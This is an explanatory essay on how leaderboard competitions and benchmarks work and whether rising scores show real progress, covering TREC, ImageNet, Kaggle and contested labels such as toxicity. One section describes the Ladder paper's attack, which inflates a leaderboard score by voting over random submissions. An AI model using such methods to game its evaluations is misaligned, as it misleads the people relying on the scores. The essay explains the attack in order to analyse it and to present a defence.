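# Do Leaderboard Competitions Measure Real Progress When the Answers Are Contested Value Judgments?

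## How leaderboard competitions work, and what counts as progress

A leaderboard competition is a public ranking of computer systems by their score on a common task. The organisers publish the task and some data, teams build systems, and a scoring program compares each system's answers with those the organisers count as correct. The format took shape in American speech research in the 1980s. It has since become the usual way to decide whether a new method beats an old one in machine learning, the branch of computing in which programs learn from examples. Some competitions offer prizes and close on a fixed date, while others stay open for years. An event that gives every team the same data, task and scoring rule is usually called a shared task, and a test that people keep using outside any one event is called a benchmark.

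For most of that history the correct answers were facts or close to it, such as which words a speaker uttered or which digit someone wrote. More recently, organisers have ranked systems on deciding whether a comment is toxic or an act is wrong, questions on which informed and careful people keep disagreeing. A rising score might then mean that the systems judge better, or only that they have learned to match whoever supplied the answers, and nobody can tell which from the ranking alone.

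### The parts of a competition

MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits from 1998, shows the parts of a leaderboard competition in simple form. Its common version contains 60,000 training images, which teams use to build their systems, and a held-out test set of 10,000 more, used only for scoring. Every image has a label giving the digit, and the labels of the test images, also called gold labels, make up the answer key. A metric turns a system's answers into a number, here the percentage of digits it gets wrong, and the leaderboard ranks the systems by that number. Yann LeCun, one of MNIST's creators, kept such a table on a personal website for several years. *Fairness and machine learning* (Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, 2021) reproduces a snapshot from February 1999, in which a simple linear method misread 12 per cent of the test digits and the best entry, a combination of neural networks,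 misread 0.7 per cent.

Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, write the score as an average. A system f receives n test items x₁, …, xₙ with gold labels y₁, …, yₙ, and its empirical error is

R̂(f) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

where ℓ is the penalty for a single answer, for instance 1 if it differs from the label and 0 if it matches. The formula has no term for the truth. It has only the yᵢ, which somebody had to supply. With digits, few people will lose sleep over the difference.

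Large prize contests often take the added precaution of picking the winner with data that the leaderboard doesn't use. The Netflix Prize, which ran from October 2006 to September 2009, offered $1 million for better predictions of how subscribers would rate films. Netflix kept about three million ratings secret, computed a running leaderboard from half of them and saved the other half to pick the winner. Barocas and colleagues report that 5,169 teams sent in 44,014 submissions. Teams therefore had many chances to tune their systems to the leaderboard half, but they got no feedback from the half that decided the prize.

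### Where the format came from

In 1966 John Pierce, an executive at Bell Labs, wrote a pessimistic report on machine translation for the US National Academies. Three years later he wrote a much harsher letter about speech recognition, comparing its appeal to funders with that of schemes for "turning water into gasoline, extracting gold from the sea". According to *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024), a sociological history of AI research, Pierce's criticism largely ended American funding for computational work on language until 1986, apart from one programme in the early 1970s. The paper's history of this episode draws on an account by Mark Liberman, a linguist who had worked at Bell Labs.

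Funding resumed on the condition that DARPA, the US military's research agency, would set a common task and outsiders at NIST, the government's standards institute, would score the results. Accounts differ on whose idea this was. Koch and Peterson credit Allen Sears, a programme manager, with proposing it in 1985 and Charles Wayne with organising the first contest. *A survey of 25 years of evaluation* (Church and Hestness, 2019) names only Wayne. At the 2011 meeting of the American Association for the Advancement of Science, Liberman recalled that the arrangement began as insurance against fraud and turned out to be a very good way for researchers to learn from one another.

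Two speech recognition systems entered in 1987. Carnegie Mellon University's used hand-written rules, while the company BBN's was statistical and estimated from recordings how probable each sequence of sounds was. The statistical system won narrowly. The next year five more teams joined, and the statistical system won by a wide margin. Counting correctly transcribed words settled much of a dispute that the two camps had argued over for years without result.

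This was possible because neither camp could easily dispute the answer key. TIMIT, a speech collection that DARPA funded and NIST first issued in 1988, contains recordings of 630 speakers each reading ten sentences from a prepared set, so the organisers knew the words before anyone spoke them. Researchers quickly accepted the new testing. Kenneth Church, quoted by Barocas and colleagues, recalled that some who had objected to two tests a year were soon testing themselves every hour.

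Liberman called the arrangement the common task framework. David Donoho, a statistician at Stanford, gives it much of the credit for how quickly machine learning later advanced. In *Data Science at the Singularity* (2023), he calls the format radical for its clarity and simplicity but also for "its narrowness of focus", and argues that contests, combined with shared data and code, did more for the field than any particular technique.

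Koch and Peterson give more weight to the narrowness. They grant that competitions unified AI research, which had been split into schools around figures such as Marvin Minsky and John McCarthy, who disagreed about what intelligence was and what made a theory of it good. Benchmarks let researchers skip that argument, since any method that raised accuracy was worth considering. But accuracy then displaced other qualities that scientists value in a method, such as needing little data and having some explanation of why it works. When only a top score earns publication, the safest research project is a small adjustment to the current winner. Koch and Peterson interviewed 45 people and traced five approaches through 90,000 papers from 1993 to 2018. Work on deep learning (neural networks with many layers) rose sharply from 2013, while work on the other approaches stayed flat.

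In a field growing that fast, anything that stays flat has a shrinking share. But the timing doesn't show how much of the change came from leaderboards and how much from graphics processors and company money, which Koch and Peterson also name as causes. Donoho may have unintentionally given better evidence for their case. He thinks that other methods would have improved about as much as deep learning did if they had drawn the same investment, and that deep learning drew it because a neural network won one image contest in 2012. If he is right, the leaderboard influenced the field's direction as well as measuring how fast it advanced.

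### What a higher score is evidence for

Suppose a toxicity detector's score on a leaderboard rises from 90 to 95 per cent. Its builders may conclude that it will also do better on new comments from the same website, that it will do better on other websites or in the daily work of moderators, or that it has become better at recognising toxicity. People move from one of these conclusions to the next without noticing. Freiesleben and Zezulka, who treat benchmarks as measuring instruments much like psychological tests, argue that a score supports a conclusion only together with further assumptions, and each of these conclusions needs different assumptions.

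For the gain to hold on fresh data of the same kind, the test items must be independent of the systems under test, be drawn independently from one unchanging source, and be numerous enough for the average score to be stable. Heavy reuse of a test set can undermine the first condition. If a team submits a hundred variants of equal quality and keeps the one with the highest score, it has picked the variant whose mistakes happened to miss those particular items, and the advantage vanishes on new ones. Researchers call such a gain adaptive overfitting, and it can arise without any cheating. Contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in a system's training data, breaks independence more directly. According to textbook theory, public test sets should have failed long ago. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning",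 because practitioners put test data online that statisticians would have kept secret, and the method worked anyway. ImageNet and Kaggle offer the longest records of how much reuse distorts results in practice.

A gain that holds up on new data from the same source may still not carry over to data from a different source. MNIST's images came from the NIST collection, in which Census Bureau employees wrote the training digits and high school students wrote the test digits, so a system that scored well had coped with a change of writers. MNIST's creators mixed the two groups before dividing the images again, which allowed a cleaner comparison of methods but gave weaker evidence of how a system would handle a new group of writers. Carrying a gain over to practical use is a further step. The algorithm that won the Netflix prize had a real lead on the secret ratings, but Netflix never put it into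 service.

Construct validity, a term from psychological testing, is the extent to which a score reflects the quality it is said to measure. (Freiesleben and Zezulka also apply the term to the other two conclusions, but the narrower sense is more convenient.) For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models, the programs behind chatbots. About 78 per cent of the benchmark papers defined what they were measuring. The reviewers judged nearly half of those definitions to be contested, including that of "harmlessness", and found that only 53 per cent of all the papers offered evidence that the benchmark measured its target. On papers read by two reviewers, agreement was moderate (0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), so the percentages are approximate, but the shortfall in evidence is too large to be explained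 by the reviewers' disagreements.

Construct validity can fail even when everything else goes well. Suppose all the annotators, the people who supply the judgments for an answer key, treat swearing as toxic and polite contempt as harmless. A detector of swear words would then score high on the original test, on fresh comments and on another website, provided that similar people labelled the comments there. Yet it would miss any toxic comment that contained no swearing, and the annotators' unanimity would not reveal the problem. Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, warn that annotation teams rely on agreement as their main sign of quality, although annotators can agree and still share the same misreading of the concept.

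Competition can also weaken the link between a score and the quality it is meant to measure. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities in monetary policy broke down once central banks based decisions on them. Marilyn Strathern later gave Goodhart's law its familiar wording, which *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) quotes as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation* (2022) explains how the law applies to leaderboards. Researchers first find that a score correlates with real quality in existing systems. Teams then build new systems to raise the score, but nobody has checked whether the correlation holds for these systems.

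*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form of the law, in which pushing the measure further does nothing for the goal, from a strong form, in which it does harm. The paper proves that the outcome depends on how the discrepancy between measure and goal is distributed. Very roughly, if large discrepancies are extremely rare, the top systems still rank high mostly because of real quality. If large discrepancies are more common (a "long tail"), a search for the highest score increasingly finds systems that the measure overrates. The law therefore doesn't justify dismissing every rising score, but it is a reason to ask how wrong the metric can be about a single system. For toxicity or wrongness, that is hard to estimate, because the estimate needs a second, better standard to compare with.

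### When the answers are value judgments

One of the sentences TIMIT's speakers read aloud was "Nothing is as offensive as innocence." Anyone can check which words a speaker said, but whether a remark is offensive is often a different kind of question. A competition that asks systems to answer it may be setting a contested value task, which is a task whose answers are value judgments on which informed, careful people persistently disagree.

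Annotators disagree over labels for different reasons, so their disagreement does not prove that a task is of this sort. An annotator at the end of a long shift might mark "Thanks for fixing the link" as toxic by mistake, but would withdraw the label on a second look. *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* (2026) counts fatigue and inattention among the causes of random disagreement. Researchers at the TREC document-search contests have studied for decades how such disagreement affects rankings.

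Disagreement caused by ambiguity needs a different remedy, which is to give annotators the missing context. *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (2026) gives the example of a text containing a reclaimed slur, a term of abuse that the targeted group has adopted for its own use. Annotators who cannot see who wrote the text have to guess whether the author belongs to that group. Two annotators with the same view of slurs may guess differently, but their labels can agree once the organisers reveal the author.

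Suppose two annotators disagree about a comment that ridicules a religion's founder on an open debating forum. Both know who wrote it, for whom, and what the words mean. One regards ridicule of beliefs as a normal part of public argument, while the other thinks it degrades the believers. Neither has overlooked anything, so there is no correct answer for more careful labelling to recover. A thousand more annotators would show more exactly how many people hold each view, but someone would still have to decide whose view goes into the answer key.

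Organisers can remove such a disagreement from the data by writing a rule, for example that mockery of religious figures counts as toxic. Annotators who follow the rule will agree, and a system can learn it. The ranking then measures how well systems apply the organisers' rule. That may be well worth knowing, but someone who rejects the rule has no reason to call the winner a better judge of toxicity.

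It is not very clear how much of the disagreement in real data is of this last kind. For *ToxiREX* (2026), a dataset on toxicity in conversations, annotators reviewed and sorted their disagreements. Before correction, they had given identical answers on between 34 and 82 per cent of comments, depending on the question. After they fixed errors and set aside answers that did not really conflict, the figure was at least 72 per cent for every question. They classed most of the remaining disagreements as subjective. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) likewise cites an earlier study in which subjectivity outweighed sloppiness, ambiguity and missing information as a source of disagreement about offensive language. But "subjective" in *ToxiREX* usually meant that annotators had read a comment differently while accepting the other reading as legitimate, and some of those readings might converge with more context.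 The category includes clashes of values, but it cannot be used to count them.

Moral realists would object to the claim that the ridicule case has no correct answer. They hold that moral questions have correct answers whatever anyone thinks, and that one of the two annotators is simply mistaken. They may be right, but that would not help the organisers much, because a competition can't score entries without an agreed procedure for finding the answer. Mathematicians who disagree about an unproved conjecture at least agree that a proof would settle it. Two realists who disagree about whether an act is wrong may have no procedure that both would accept, even though they agree that an answer exists.

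## TREC: document search judged by people who disagree

The Text REtrieval Conference (TREC) is a yearly evaluation of search systems, run since 1992 by NIST, the American standards institute that scored the early speech contests. TREC's answer keys record which documents are relevant to which requests, and relevance is harder to determine than the words in a recording. Two careful people can read the same request, imagine different needs behind it and mark different documents as relevant. Few of these disagreements are about values, but they are too common to dismiss as careless mistakes, and NIST measured how they affect the rankings.

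### How TREC builds an answer key

Charles Wayne, the DARPA manager who had organised the first speech contest, asked for a large collection of documents on which to test search software, and TREC grew out of that request. Donna Harman, a researcher at NIST, built the collection and persuaded DARPA to open it to outsiders. The first round used about 750,000 documents, according to *Economic Impact Assessment of NIST’s Text REtrieval Conference (TREC) Program* (Rowe, Wood and colleagues, 2010). The largest collection in common use until then had about 12,000.

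In TREC's main task, ad hoc search, each team runs about 50 new requests, called topics, against a fixed set of documents and returns a ranked list for each. One topic from 1995 asked about the prospects of Quebec's separatists achieving independence. Banks, Over and Zhang explain that the assessors who propose the topics are retired information analysts, and that each usually judges the documents for his or her own topics. Harman adds in *Overview of the Fourth Text REtrieval Conference (TREC-4)* that the topics came from questions the assessors really wanted answered. The answer key for a topic therefore usually comes from the person who asked the question, who can say with some authority whether a document helped.

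No assessor can read half a million documents for every topic, so NIST merges the 100 highest-ranked documents from each submitted run into a pool and asks the assessor to read only those. Documents outside the pool are counted as not relevant. At TREC-4, in 1995, the ad hoc runs could have supplied up to 4,000 documents per topic, but the systems found many of the same ones. On average, the pool held 1,345 documents, and the assessor marked about 115 of them as relevant.

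The assumption that the judged documents include all the relevant ones is false, though not badly so. When assessors read the second hundred documents from the TREC-3 runs, they found a median of 30 more relevant documents per ad hoc topic, or about one for each run. In *Philosophy of IR Evaluation*, a set of slides, the NIST researcher Ellen Voorhees cites a study by Justin Zobel that found the missing documents were spread fairly evenly across systems. The gaps therefore lowered every system's score without favouring any system much.

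The usual score is mean average precision. The scoring program goes down a system's list and, at each relevant document, calculates the share of documents so far that are relevant. It averages these shares over all the relevant documents for the topic, counting zero for any the system missed, and then averages the results over topics.

### Did search get better?

Comparing scores from successive years doesn't show whether systems improved, because each year brings new topics and some sets are harder than others. At TREC-4 the organisers cut the topics from an average of 119 words to 16, and scores fell sharply. City University in London scored 36 per cent lower than the year before with much the same methods. The University of Massachusetts scored 34 per cent lower, although its new algorithm improved results on the new topics by almost 5 per cent.

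Chris Buckley and colleagues, who developed the SMART search system at Cornell University, avoided the problem by running each year's version of SMART on other years' tasks. Harman and Buckley (2009), in *Overview of the Reliable Information Access Workshop*, plot how the 1992 to 1998 versions performed on the tasks from TREC-1 to TREC-7. Effectiveness roughly doubled, so a search that put three good documents in the top ten in 1992 put six there by 1998.

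Easier topics can't explain this gain, since the old and new versions were tested on the same ones. Tuning to a familiar test is also an unlikely explanation, at least for the later tasks, because TREC wrote new topics every year and teams submitted their results before the assessors had judged anything. SMART is only one system, but Harman and Buckley regard it as representative, since other leading systems performed comparably. Rowe and colleagues cite an earlier report by Buckley's group of gains averaging 20 to 25 per cent a year between 1992 and 1997. Those gains would compound to at least a factor of 2.5, so the two accounts don't quite agree, but both describe large gains on unchanged tests.

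The reruns don't show that TREC caused the improvement, or that it was worth anything outside the laboratory. NIST hired Rowe and colleagues at the research institute RTI International to estimate TREC's economic effect. They compared its costs and benefits with those of an imagined world without TREC, using contingent valuation, which means asking people directly how much something is worth to them. Of the 404 respondents, 93 were based in the United States, most of them at universities. The study estimated the benefits to researchers between 1991 and 2009 at $105 million, or $153 million when extrapolated to organisations beyond the sample, against costs of about $30 million. After discounting, each dollar spent on TREC had returned between $3.35 and $5.07.

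Respondents also estimated that people could find what they wanted on the web in about half the time it had taken in 1999, and they credited TREC with 32 per cent of that improvement. This figure is hard to interpret because it averages opinions about how search would have developed without TREC, and almost all the respondents who gave an estimate had used TREC's data. Hal Varian, Google's chief economist, praised TREC in an interview for the study but thought it had mattered less to web search since the early 2000s, when its collections fell behind those of the search companies. Although the survey is decent evidence that practitioners found TREC useful, it only weakly supports any estimate of how much TREC improved their products.

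### What happened when other people judged the documents

The SMART results still depend on one person's judgment per topic. If a different assessor would have ranked the systems differently, a higher score may only mean a closer match to one retired analyst's preferences.

Voorhees (1998) tested this with the TREC-4 topics. After the primary assessor had judged a topic, two secondary assessors independently judged a sample of the same documents, which produced three sets of judgments for each of 48 topics. Parry, Fröbe and colleagues (2025), who repeated the experiment on newer data in *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Shelf Life of Test Collections*, report that the sample contained up to 200 documents that the primary assessor had marked relevant and 200 that the assessor had rejected. A NIST slide on the study, *Experiment 1*, lists 14 assessors.

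By one measure the assessors agreed well. Harman reports that all three gave the same verdict on about 72 per cent of the documents, and that the primary assessor agreed with either of the others on 88 per cent. But many of these agreements are about documents that nobody would think relevant. A stricter measure, overlap, is the number of documents that both assessors call relevant divided by the number that at least one of them calls relevant. If two assessors each mark 20 out of 100 documents as relevant, and 12 of those are the same, they agree on 84 documents, but their overlap is 12 out of 28, or 43 per cent. In Voorhees's data the overlap was around 40 per cent between two assessors and about 30 per cent across all three.

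Voorhees then made new answer keys by choosing one of the three assessors for each topic and using that assessor's judgments. With 48 topics there are 3⁴⁸ such keys, so Voorhees scored the TREC-4 runs on a sample of them. Voorhees also made keys in which a document counted as relevant if any assessor had marked it relevant, and others in which it counted only if all three had.

To compare the resulting rankings, Voorhees used Kendall's tau, which looks at every pair of systems and asks whether two rankings put them in the same order. With n systems there are n(n−1)/2 pairs. If D of them appear in opposite orders, then

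τ = 1 − 2D / (n(n−1)/2)

Tau is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed rankings, and 0 when half the pairs have changed order. D is also the number of swaps between neighbours needed to turn one ranking into the other.

NIST's *Consistency*, another slide on the work, gives a mean tau of 0.938. Thirty-three runs searched the full TREC-4 collection, which makes 528 pairs, and at 0.938 about 16 of those pairs change order. Parry and colleagues list a lower figure, 0.890, for the published study, which also covered documents from TREC-6. At that value, about 29 of 528 pairs would change order. Either way, assessors who shared fewer than half of their relevant documents produced almost the same ranking of systems.

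The scores were much less stable. A system's average precision rose or fell depending on the assessor, but the other systems' scores mostly moved with it. Voorhees therefore warns that an absolute score has little meaning and that nobody should compare scores from different TREC collections. The rankings stayed stable with other topics, other measures and other groups of assessors, and when a group's joint verdict replaced a single person's. For question-answering systems at TREC-8, NIST's *Compute Correlation among Rankings* gives mean taus of about 0.96.

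### Why the order held

A simplified case shows how a key with so many disputed entries can still rank systems correctly. Suppose that every document is either relevant or not, and that a system classifies a share a of them correctly. Suppose also that each recorded label is wrong with probability e, whatever the system does. The system matches the recorded label when both are right, which has probability a(1−e), and also when both are wrong, which has probability (1−a)e. Its measured accuracy is therefore

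a(1−e) + (1−a)e = e + a(1−2e)

With e = 0.2, a system that is right 80 per cent of the time scores 68 per cent, and one that is right 75 per cent of the time scores 65. The gap shrinks from five points to three, but the better system stays ahead, as it will for any e below one half. Because the gap is smaller, it takes nearly three times as many documents to tell the two systems apart with the same confidence.

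This reasoning assumes that label errors are unrelated to the systems' errors. If 20 per cent of the labels are still wrong, but more often on documents that the worse system, B, also gets wrong, the ranking can reverse. For example, half the labels might be wrong where B is mistaken, and a tenth where B is right. B then matches the answer key on 67.5 per cent of documents by being right and on another 12.5 per cent by sharing its errors, for a total of 80 per cent. If the wrong labels remain unrelated to the mistakes of the better system, A, it still scores 68 per cent. B wins by 12 points, and adding more documents would only make the wrong result look more certain.

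There was little reason to expect this at TREC in the 1990s. The systems worked mainly by matching and weighting words, the ad hoc topics were new to them, and each assessor's habits affected only a few of about 50 topics. An assessor who was unusually strict about Quebec would have lowered most systems' scores on that topic. The assumption is less safe where judgments differ by group, as they can with toxicity, because a system may then consistently match one group's judgments.

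Voorhees's result therefore shows only that these assessors' disagreements had little to do with the differences between these systems, not that disagreement doesn't matter. The e in the formula is an error rate, which presupposes a right answer. That simplification is tolerable for relevance, because the person who wrote the topic knows what they were looking for, and a secondary assessor who judges differently may have misjudged what that person needed.

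### Ten years of improvements on old tests

By TREC-7, in 1998, SMART's gains had levelled off. Harman and Buckley attribute this partly to researchers moving on to newer tasks such as web search, and partly to the wide variation between topics. The early techniques had helped with most topics, but later ones helped with some and hurt with others, so the average stayed the same.

*Improvements that don't add up* (Armstrong, Moffat and colleagues, 2009) gathered results on TREC collections from papers at two leading conferences, covering 1998 to 2008 for one and 2004 to 2008 for the other. The papers reported improvements in dozens of experiments, many of them statistically significant, yet scores showed no upward trend over the decade. The papers generally compared new methods with weak baselines, often ones that scored below the median system in the original TREC round. Only a handful of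 experiments beat the best automatic system from that round.

Papers can truthfully report gains every year without beating the best earlier system. Suppose that the best system in the original round scored 0.30. A paper that raises a baseline from 0.20 to 0.24 can report a 20 per cent gain, and so can next year's paper if it starts again from 0.20. Armstrong, Zobel and colleagues conclude in *Relative Significance is Insufficient* that a decade of development had apparently not led to better systems.

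TREC's own rounds don't show much more progress. Armstrong, Moffat and Webber ran five publicly available search systems, in 17 configurations, on nine TREC collections from 1994 to 2005, and compared the original entries with the results. Neither the median entries nor the best ones had improved overall. Together with the SMART curve, this suggests that most of the lasting gains in ad hoc search came in TREC's first few years. Rerunning the systems still produced a finding, since it revealed a plateau that the papers had obscured.

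Jimmy Lin, a computer scientist at the University of Waterloo, saw the old habit return when researchers began applying neural networks to search. In an essay, Lin (2018) discussed two recent papers whose systems beat their chosen baselines but did no better than a well-tuned older method that matched words and added related terms to the query. Two papers are only anecdotal evidence, but the following year Lin and colleagues checked more systematically, using published results on a TREC collection from 2004, and again found no upward trend. They also tried five neural models on top of a strong baseline, one of which improved it significantly.

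Neural systems have since become much better than older methods. On a TREC collection from 2019, Parry and colleagues found that 41 per cent of the top ten documents from BM25, a standard word-matching method of the 1990s, were relevant, against 71 per cent for a system that used OpenAI's GPT-4o to reorder the results. Lin's complaint was about how researchers made comparisons, so the success of neural search doesn't refute it. Lin noted that researchers in computational linguistics, by contrast, copy the table of earlier results into each new paper and add their own, which creates an informal leaderboard. Search research may have suffered from having too little of a leaderboard between the live rounds.

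### What a live round has that reuse lacks

In a live round, every team gets topics that nobody has seen, and the assessors start work only after the teams have submitted their results. Every team's top documents can go into the pool, and builders can't avoid having their system compared with its strongest rivals. A researcher who downloads the collection five years later has none of these protections. The topics and judgments are public by then, so the researcher can adjust a method until it does well on them and choose which earlier systems to compare it with.

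Scoring with the old key may also be unfair to a new system, because relevant documents that no earlier system found count as mistakes. Slides from CLEF (2020), a European counterpart of TREC, describe a way to estimate this risk. The organisers delete from the key every relevant document that only one team found, rescore all the systems and see how far that team falls. According to Voorhees, the early ad hoc collections were not biased against new systems. But NIST discourages reuse of a 2021 collection, because the document set had grown so much that the pools missed too many relevant documents.

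Parry and colleagues looked for a subtler effect of reuse. Developers often train new search models to imitate older ones that scored well, so the original assessors' preferences could pass from one generation of models to the next, even if nobody trained a model on the test judgments. To check, eight academics rejudged documents for the 43 topics of a popular 2019 collection, with two judges per topic. Each topic was just a search query, with no description of what the searcher needed. For "types of dysarthria from cerebral palsy", one judge imagined a patient's sibling who wanted to know what to expect of this speech disorder. Another imagined a reader who already knew the medical terms, and rejected almost everything.

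The rankings still agreed closely, with a mean tau of 0.897. The exceptions were mostly systems that used large language models or had learned from their output. Several of those using GPT-4o dropped under the new judgments, while RankZephyr, a smaller model trained on the output of a larger one, often rose. Parry and colleagues had suspected that such systems overfit the official judgments, but they think GPT-4o most likely dropped because it is sensitive to the order in which it receives the documents. The evidence for inherited preferences is at most suggestive.

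They also scored the new judges' verdicts against the official key, as if the verdicts were a search system's results. Combined, the judges reached about 0.81 on a measure where 1 is perfect, and the best systems already score between 0.78 and 0.80. A system that reached 0.90 would have to predict the original assessors' verdicts better than other careful people can. At that level, the score would not show whether the system was a better search engine or had only picked up those assessors' habits.

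### Judgments by language models

Rejudging is expensive. The eight academics had to assess more than a thousand documents each, on average, and a language model could do the work for far less. Search researchers now disagree about whether it should. Supporters argue from Voorhees's result that if one assessor can replace another without much change to the ranking, then a model that agrees with assessors about as well as they agree with one another should be able to replace them too. It could also judge many more documents than people have time to read, which would fill the gaps that pooling leaves. Ian Soboroff of NIST, whom Parry and colleagues cite, rejects the idea in the title of a 2024 paper, *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments*.

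The argument in favour relies on the same assumption as the formula, but that assumption is doubtful here. A retired analyst's quirks have little to do with how a search system works, but a language model may well share its quirks with systems that use the same model or have learned from its output, and these systems are now among the strongest entrants. The model's wrong labels would then tend to match these systems' own errors, as they did for system B, and raise their scores. A high average tau between human and model judgments would be only partly reassuring, because a few entrants near the top, where the ranking matters most, could still have a consistent advantage.

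Even if the judging model favoured no entrant, a system that interpreted a request more accurately than the judge would lose points wherever the two disagreed, so the evaluation could not show that the system was better than the judge. Human assessors also mark down good answers that they fail to appreciate. But an assessor who wrote the topic has a claim to know what would satisfy it, while a model can only infer this from the same 16 words.

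## ImageNet and Kaggle: what happens when a test set is reused for years

TREC's organisers wrote new topics every year, so nobody could tune a system to them in advance. Image recognition researchers, by contrast, tested their systems on the same pictures for most of the 2010s and published whatever raised the score. Several groups have since checked how much this distorted the results.

Much of the evidence comes from two image collections, ImageNet and CIFAR-10. The competition version of ImageNet sorts photographs into 1,000 classes, such as goldfish and thrones, and researchers usually compared systems on a set of 50,000 photographs whose labels were public. CIFAR-10 is much smaller, with tiny pictures in ten classes such as frogs, trucks and ships. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* reports that more than 15,000 papers include CIFAR-10 results, and researchers will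 have run many more tests than they published.

ImageNet's answer key is close to factual. Its creators used search engines to find candidate photographs for each class, then showed them to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. The workers clicked on the pictures that showed the class, such as a throne, and a picture went into the test set if a convincing majority had chosen it.

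Kaggle, a website that has hosted machine learning competitions since 2010, takes the same precaution as Netflix did. It divides each test set into a public part, used for the leaderboard scores during the competition, and a private part, used to choose the winner. The difference between an old entry's two scores estimates how much its public score overstated its performance.

### The luck of the highest score

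Suppose that 1,000 teams enter systems that are all right 80 per cent of the time and that make their mistakes independently. On a test of n items, each score varies around 80 per cent with a standard error of

σ = √(0.8 × 0.2 / n)

With 10,000 items, the standard error σ is 0.4 points, so most scores fall within a point of the system's true accuracy. But people look at the top of a leaderboard, and the highest score tends to be a lucky one. If k equally accurate systems are scored independently, the highest score is usually no more than about σ√(2 ln k) above their true accuracy, where ln is the natural logarithm. For 1,000 systems, √(2 ln k) is 3.7, so the winner's score can be up to about 1.5 points too high. With only 500 items, σ is 1.8 points and the winner's score can be up to about 6.6 points too high.

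The number of entries matters much less than the size of the test. A million independent entries on 10,000 items would raise the limit only from 1.5 points to 2.1.

### Entries that learn from earlier scores

That calculation assumes that nobody looks at a score before building the next entry. Real competitors routinely do, and in theory this can make the error far larger. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack on a contest with yes-or-no answers that needs no knowledge of the task. The attacker submits many lists of random answers, discards every list that scores below half, and combines the others by majority vote on each item. Each remaining list is right slightly more often than chance on the leaderboard's items, and the vote adds up these advantages.

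With 1,000 random lists (k) and 4,000 leaderboard items (n), the combined entry should score about 61 per cent, while the best single list would score about 53. On any other data the combined entry is right half the time, because it contains information only about the leaderboard's labels. In general, the error an attacker can create grows with √(k/n), whereas for independent entries it grows with √((log k)/n).

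Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, restricts what competitors can learn from the leaderboard. The scoring program reports a team's new score only if it beats the team's previous best by a set margin. Otherwise it repeats the old score, and the team learns only that the new entry was no clear improvement. A score between 0 and 1 can't rise by a fixed margin very often, so the number of possible sequences of replies is limited, and competitors can learn little from them. Blum and Hardt prove that with k submissions and a test set of n examples, the leaderboard's error is at most roughly on the order of the cube root of log(k)/n, however cleverly competitors choose their entries. They also prove that no leaderboard can guarantee an error smaller than the order of √(log(k)/n).

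A practical version of the Ladder automatically sets the margin at one standard error of the difference between the new entry and the previous best. In a simulated attack on a leaderboard with 4,000 labels, Kaggle's usual method soon produced scores far from the true ones, while the Ladder's scores stayed close. Blum and Hardt then used the Ladder to rescore 1,785 real submissions to a Kaggle contest on predicting photo quality and got almost the same ranking as Kaggle had. Little overfitting had occurred in that contest, so this test shows only that the Ladder does no harm in ordinary use.

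The protection weakens if a competitor opens several accounts, because each account gets its own replies. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the amount of test data needed to keep the error within a given limit grows in proportion to the number of accounts.

### New test sets for old benchmarks

If the gains on ImageNet came from years of reusing the test set, they should shrink on new pictures. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, following the original procedures as closely as they could. For CIFAR-10, they drew 2,000 pictures from the larger collection its creators had used, and two of the researchers did the labelling that students had done for the original. For ImageNet, they took photographs uploaded to Flickr in about the same period as the originals,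 showed each one to at least ten Mechanical Turk workers, and selected 10,000. They then ran a decade of published systems on the old and new sets.

Every system was less accurate on the new pictures, by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet, where the best system fell from 83 per cent to 72. But the rankings hardly changed. On ImageNet, AlexNet, the neural network that won the 2012 image contest, ranked 64th on both the original and the new pictures, and the system that ranked first on the original pictures ranked third on the new ones.

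The pattern of the drops is more informative than their size. On ImageNet, a system's new accuracy was roughly

new = 1.11 × old − 20.2

in percentage points. A system that had scored 60 per cent would score about 46 on the new pictures, and one that had scored 80 would score about 69, so a lead of 20 points grew to 22. On CIFAR-10 the multiplier was 1.7. Adaptive overfitting should produce the opposite pattern, because the builders of the newest systems had the most earlier results to learn from, and their systems should therefore have lost the most. Recht and colleagues concede that reuse might have inflated every score by about the same amount, which would have left the order intact. Their experiment can't rule that out.

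They suspected instead that the new pictures were slightly harder, and made two more ImageNet test sets to see how much this could matter. All three sets came from the same pool of Flickr photographs, and the researchers had removed incorrect labels from each. The sets differed in selection frequency, the share of workers who had clicked on a picture as an example of its class. Accuracy fell by about 12 points on the set meant to match the original, where the average frequency was 73 per cent. It fell by 3 points on a set that averaged 85 per cent, and rose by 2 on one that averaged 93 per cent. The choice of pictures moved scores by 14 points, about the gap between the best and worst of the neural networks that came after AlexNet.

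The matched set was supposed to be as easy as the original, but it was harder. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) traced most of the discrepancy to the matching itself. With about ten workers per picture, a selection frequency is only a rough estimate. Suppose seven out of ten workers select a picture. If it comes straight from Flickr, where many pictures are poor examples of their class, it is probably a poor example that was selected unusually often by chance. If it comes from ImageNet, whose creators had already removed the poor examples, it is more likely a good one that happened to get fewer selections than usual. Matching the two as equals therefore makes the new test set harder.

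Engstrom and colleagues compare this with matching a pile of fair coins to a pile of rigged coins that always land heads. If you flip every coin ten times, a few of the fair ones will land heads every time. Their results match those of the rigged coins, but they will still land tails about half the time on later flips.

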